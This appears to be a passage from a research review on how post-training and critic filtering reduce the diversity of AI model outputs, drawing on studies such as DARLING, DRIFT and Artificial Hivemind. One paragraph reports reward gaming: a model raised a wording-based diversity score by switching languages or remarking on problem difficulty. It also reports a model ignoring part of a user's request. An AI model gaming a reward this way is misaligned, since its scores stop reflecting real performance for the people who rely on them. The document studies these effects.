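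The count of distinct answers favours DARLING somewhat, because the benchmark's classifier and the one used in training were trained on the same human judgements. Mathematics is a more independent test, since answers are scored against a key. For a model with 4 billion parameters, average pass@128 on four competitions was 50.2% before training, 53.4% after training for correctness alone and 61.0% with DARLING. Pass@1 was 14.3% before training, 23.4% after training for correctness alone and 26.9% with DARLING. Rewarding difference therefore improved both accuracy and coverage, although training for correctness alone hadn't reduced average coverage.

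A difference score based on wording was easier to exploit. In mathematics, the model often raised its score by switching languages or commenting on the problem's difficulty, and its accuracy fell slightly below that of the model trained only for correctness. A score based on meaning also had side effects. When a user asked for one place to buy a wallet and said they didn't need to hear the reasoning, a larger Llama model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it named three different shops in four answers but ignored part of the request by explaining each choice at length.

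*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) measures the diversity of a whole group of responses with the determinant of their similarity matrix. For two responses with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 1 if they have nothing in common and 0 if they are identical. In a larger group, one exact copy is enough to make the determinant zero. An average distance penalizes copies less, since four responses that form two identical pairs can still have an average distance of 0.67 if the pairs are completely different from each other.

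### DRIFT and image generators

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, apply reinforcement learning to image generators with a method called DRIFT. It makes three changes to the usual training:

- The generator makes twice as many images as it needs for each prompt, and training uses a tightly clustered half of them.
- Random noise alters the numbers that represent the prompt, so that the same words lead to a wider range of images.
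- Each image earns a capped bonus for differing from the others in its group.

Training only on images with similar scores is meant to preserve diversity by preventing a few images with extreme scores from pulling the generator strongly towards one style. In a test, this selection preserved 9% to 31% more diversity at equal reward than training on images with widely spread scores.

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The reward comes from PickScore, a model of human preferences that also served as the critic in training. DreamSim measures visual difference, and the Vendi score estimates the effective number of distinct images.

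| Training | Reward | DreamSim diversity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.75 | 79.0 |
| Quality only | 0.59 | 0.38 | 36.9 |
| Quality, with a penalty for leaving the original model | 0.55 | 0.42 | 43.7 |
| DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.57 | 44.9 |

Training for quality alone roughly halved diversity, as measured by both DreamSim and the Vendi score. DRIFT recovered about 52% of the loss according to DreamSim but only 19% according to the Vendi score. The Vendi score is probably the better guide, because DRIFT's training also used DreamSim. DRIFT was only slightly more diverse on the Vendi score than the model with the simple penalty, though its reward was much higher. All three scores are automatic, so it is unclear whether people would prefer the images.

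Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that the bonus doesn't change which generator is optimal. But in their derivation, the bonus adds up to a reward for how different the finished image is, which would normally change the optimum. The measured results therefore support DRIFT more strongly than the proof does.

The reinforcement-learning results apply only partly to critic filtering. Unlike a filter, reinforcement learning makes even good outputs less likely if they score below their group's average, and it does so over many small updates. The large losses in the quality-only versions of DARLING and DRIFT may therefore overstate the effect of one filtering pass. A difference bonus may also help less in a filter. In reinforcement learning, a rare plot loses its bonus as it becomes common, which limits its spread. A filter that scores a fixed set of candidates once can't adjust the bonus until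 the next round.

### Critics trained alongside the writer

A fixed critic can become less useful as the student changes. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, address this problem in creative writing and research reports, where no program can check the answer. Their critic writes feedback instead of giving a score, and both models train in each of three rounds:

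1. The writer answers a prompt, the critic writes four different pieces of feedback, and the writer revises its answer in response to each.
2. A judge model scores whether each piece of feedback identified a real weakness, whether the writer acted on it and whether that aspect improved. The critic trains on these scores.
3. The updated critic gives feedback on new answers. A judge that can't see the feedback picks out revisions that are better than the originals, and the writer trains to prefer them.

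On a writing benchmark, the writer scored 72.33 before training, 75.96 after training with a critic that was trained only once, and 76.72 after training with a critic trained alongside it. With an untrained critic 15 times as large, it scored 75.41. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, at least two of three student raters preferred the writer with the co-trained critic on 36 prompts and the writer with the once-trained critic on five.

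The content of the feedback mattered. Before the writer was trained, revising with the trained critic's feedback raised scores by 2.78 points, compared with 0.55 points for feedback the same critic had written about a different answer.

Kim and colleagues measured quality but not diversity. Feedback specific to each answer might make the answers more varied, but a critic that often suggests the same improvement would make them more alike. In theory, alternating between critics with different preferences can help preserve diversity, but a single critic lacks this protection.

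### Difference and originality

DivPO, the weighting method, DARLING and DRIFT all compare an output with others for the same prompt, so they select for diversity, not novelty. An overused plot gets a high difference score if the other candidates happen not to use it, and the score doesn't reflect whether another company's model produces the same story.

The scores are also imperfect measures of diversity, because they can miss patterns that readers might notice. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that story openings and emotional arcs became less varied even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. The preliminary explanation is that the preference data slightly favours certain patterns, and training amplifies them. A rule that rewards distance in overall meaning could allow this, since a story about a bear prince and one about a shopkeeper can differ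 in meaning but follow the same emotional arc.

Different measures of meaning can also disagree. Karouzos and colleagues found that stories were more alike in overall meaning after post-training, but the stories still made logically distinct claims.

Human ratings of creativity come somewhat closer to measuring novelty. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) trains a model to insert a marker that switches it into a freer style, like that of a model before post-training. Annotators rated its stories as more creative than those of the ordinary post-trained model in 70.3% of cases. But a reader can find a story creative because it is vivid or well told, even if the idea is old. Raters in the pun experiment judged novelty more directly, by saying whether a joke sounded familiar. A selection rule aimed at novelty would need a similar check against the training data or published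 work.

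## Observations of released language models

Researchers comparing released models have found that rival models share many ideas, a overlap that the difference scores in the selection rules above can't detect. Critic filtering is a plausible cause, since several developers say they use it, but its effect is hard to isolate because developers combine it with other methods that can also make outputs less varied.

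### What developers disclose

Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes best-of-K selection with a reward model. For each prompt, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 responses from the latest chat model and kept the one the reward model scored highest, rejecting 90% to 97% of the candidates. It used the selected responses for supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses). Meta did six rounds of post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. It also checked for repetition by grouping similar conversations and dropping those too close to ones it had already kept.

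DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 describes a threshold filter. DeepSeek discarded solutions that had wrong answers, mixed languages, or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. It combined the remaining 600,000 or so with about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and used the full set to train R1 and smaller Qwen and Llama models.

The effects of a filter can spread beyond the company that applied it. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the Think version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by two other models, R1 and QwQ-32B. Patterns that R1 picked up from DeepSeek's filtered data could therefore reappear in Olmo.

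Neither Meta nor DeepSeek released a second model trained on a random sample of the same candidates. Observers can measure how similar the released models are and use open checkpoints to see when in training the narrowing happened. Without such a second model, however, they can't separate the effects of the critic's selection from patterns in the teacher's outputs or the effects of fine-tuning itself.

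### How alike the models are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, mostly at a temperature of 1.0. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a social-media page.

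These scores are far higher than those for responses to unrelated requests, which lie between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this baseline is too low, because any two sensible answers to one request share a topic and a format. They measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Models do repeat themselves, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

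The metaphors themselves were still very repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river, versus 90.2% of responses from 43 of the models in the original study. People have used this metaphor since antiquity, so showing that models are less original than people would require human answers to the same prompt.

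Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared people and models on other tasks by giving three creativity tests to 102 people and seven models from different developers. The table shows the average distance in meaning between two people's answers and between two models' answers.

| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Think of unusual uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
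| Write a chain of associated words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| List ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' individual answers were about as original as people's by an automatic measure, so the gap is in how much answers vary across the group. Part of this gap came from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word uses for an object, the distances between answers were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. If some participants secretly used a chatbot, that probably made the human answers more alike and narrowed the gap.

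One-word answers can also be compared without embeddings. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a member of each of 95 categories and to pick any English word, generally eight times per prompt. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree and "hammer" 95% of the time when asked for a tool. When they could pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had human data. Twenty-seven models gave only answers that at least one other model also gave.

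Parikh scored each model by how improbable its answers were, in bits, given the answers of all the other models. Each extra bit means that the answers were half as likely on average. Models from the leading US labs averaged 1.54 bits, while models tuned by hobbyists or to play a persona averaged 2.50. Heavier post-training therefore goes with more conventional answers, but post-training includes much more than filtering. The most unusual model was Microsoft's Phi-4, at 5.30 bits, although Microsoft trained it largely on synthetic and heavily filtered text. Some of its unusual answers were mistakes, such as giving "barometer" as a type of weather, but a model trained on filtered data can evidently still answer differently from other models.

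Models are more alike in what they say than in how they say it. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures, using 279 prompts and 30 responses per model to each. For every measure they calculated

N = (R − B) / (R − W)

where W is the average distance between two responses from the same model to one prompt, B is the distance between responses from different models to one prompt, and R is the distance between random responses to any prompts. N is 1 if switching models adds no variety, and 0 if responses from two models to the same prompt differ as much as random ones. For overall meaning, the distances were 0.101, 0.176 and 0.895, so N was about 0.91. It was only 0.34 for shared word sequences and 0.12 for the way responses opened.

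Qiu and colleagues also compared models released between 2024 and 2026. Distances within a model fell on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while distances between models rose on 14 of 21. Newer models were therefore more repetitive but also more distinct from their rivals. Each company filtering with its own critic could explain this pattern, but so could a distinctive house style in the human-written examples. The trend also depends on the measure. Parikh found that one-word answers became more conventional across successive releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen, while those of the newest Claude models became less conventional.

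### When the narrowing happens

Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints, so Karouzos and colleagues could measure how much its responses varied in meaning after each stage of post-training. They averaged the results over 15 tasks. The table shows changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity remaining |
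|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity occurred during supervised fine-tuning, the stage where filtered examples usually enter training. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to the uniform style of its two teachers. The Instruct version supports this explanation. Its developers trained the fine-tuned Think model further on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, and it then recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. The second dataset also left out the reasoning and added new kinds of task, so the range of sources wasn't the only difference.

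Supervised fine-tuning can therefore raise or lower diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports the same for other models and datasets, including some models whose outputs were too varied for their target.

The Olmo 3 versions trained only by reinforcement learning differed mainly in their reward, so they offer a rough comparison of critics. The version rewarded for following formatting instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, while the one rewarded for code that ran correctly kept 88%. A strict test of correctness may therefore narrow outputs more than a check on format does. But the training prompts also differed, and reinforcement learning doesn't use a critic's scores the way a filter does.

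Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, ran an earlier controlled comparison. They trained the first LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and compared three ways of producing summaries:

- a model with supervised fine-tuning only
- the same model after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains it to score well with a reward model
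- the fine-tuned model with best-of-16 selection by that reward model

GPT-4 judged the summaries from best-of-16 selection better than those from RLHF, and both better than those from supervised fine-tuning alone. The researchers drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and found that RLHF had greatly reduced the variety in wording and meaning among summaries of the same post. It had also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike. With best-of-16 selection, summaries of different posts were at least as varied as the fine-tuned model's. The reward model's scoring therefore can't fully explain the loss of variety under RLHF.

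Kirk and colleagues didn't report how varied the best-of-16 summaries of a single post were, which is where selection should matter most. Their experiment comes close to testing critic filtering, but they used selection only when generating summaries and never trained a student on the results.

Other studies point to different training stages. On open checkpoints from three training pipelines, Parikh found that supervised fine-tuning did the most to make a model's one-word answers resemble those of other models, and that later stages changed little. Parikh also cites a study which found that variety within a model falls mainly during preference training. Both findings can be true, because the first concerns similarity between models and the second concerns variety within one. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that supervised and reward-based training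 affected the variety of next-token predictions differently from the variety of finished outputs. Qiu and colleagues report that a model's distinctive conventions also emerge during supervised fine-tuning, so the same stage can make models choose the same answers but present them differently.

### Rival explanations

Human raters may have a **typicality bias**, a preference for conventional text. Zhang and colleagues argued this in their 2025 paper on Verbalized Sampling, a technique that prompts a model to state several possible answers with their probabilities. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, they found that raters tend to favour responses to which a base model assigns high probability, even among equally correct ones. A critic that learned human preferences perfectly would also learn this bias, and collecting more ratings wouldn't remove it.

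The typicality bias explanation overlaps with critic filtering, since a biased critic would pass the raters' preferences on to the student. Suppose a model gives three equally good replies with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the critic's chance of accepting each is proportional to the square root of that probability. A student that reproduced the filtered data exactly would give them 70%, 25% and 5% of the time, the same as sampling the original model at a temperature of 0.67. After three rounds with the same critic, the shares would be 84%, 15% and 1%. A program that only checks answers doesn't have this bias, so typicality bias can't explain narrowing in models trained purely on checked solutions.

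Reward models may also give different scores to responses that people consider equally good. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and found that reward models agreed less well with people on responses of similar quality. In theory, a filter preserves variety among outputs that tie for the top score, so a critic that breaks these ties arbitrarily would remove good alternatives. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that human preference data can also pass on a preference for long answers and particular formatting.

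**Shared training data.** Many developers train on the same web text, such as the Common Crawl archive, and *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) suggests that this makes their models more alike. Jiang and colleagues mention that contamination with text from other models may also contribute. Parikh's results don't fit the simplest explanation based on shared data, that models repeat the most common words. In just 14 of 96 categories, the most popular answer also had the highest word frequency of the answers given. If models had chosen among those answers in proportion to word frequency, the most popular one would have averaged a 12% share rather than 63%. Web text could still matter in subtler ways, for instance if writers who want an example of a tree usually pick an oak.

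If a developer's own data and critic were the main cause of similarity between models, models from one company should be much more alike than models from different companies. Wenger and Kenett found almost no difference on the object-use test, with an average distance of 0.441 among five Llama models and 0.445 among unrelated ones. With so few models, though, the comparison was unlikely to detect a modest effect.

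*The Price of Format* (2025) links the loss of diversity to chat templates, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Other aspects of format seem to matter less. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped Olmo 3 Think from writing out its reasoning, its answers became less accurate but generally no more varied. "Oak" still came first in 95% of the replies about trees after Parikh removed the one-word limit.

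A low sampling temperature makes any model repetitive, and some companies don't reliably apply the temperature a researcher requests. But repetition persists at high temperatures. Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature to 2.0, with a safeguard against incoherent text, and 81% of pairs of responses still had a similarity above 0.7. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that models asked to choose evenly among several options picked the same one in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, that option's logit (the score from which its probability is computed) was more than 14 higher than another option's, which makes it over a million times as likely at a temperature of 1. With a gap of 14, it would still be about 1,100 times as likely at a temperature of 2.

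The model's ability to describe the even distribution suggests that the less common answers haven't necessarily disappeared from it, and prompts can bring some of them back. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors that avoided clichés or the obvious choice, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify. The number of different ideas didn't clearly rise, and they didn't test the quality of the metaphors. In Wenger and Kenett's study, a system prompt with instructions to give bold and original answers raised the distance between models on the object-use test from 0.459 to 0.576, still well short of the 0.738 between people.
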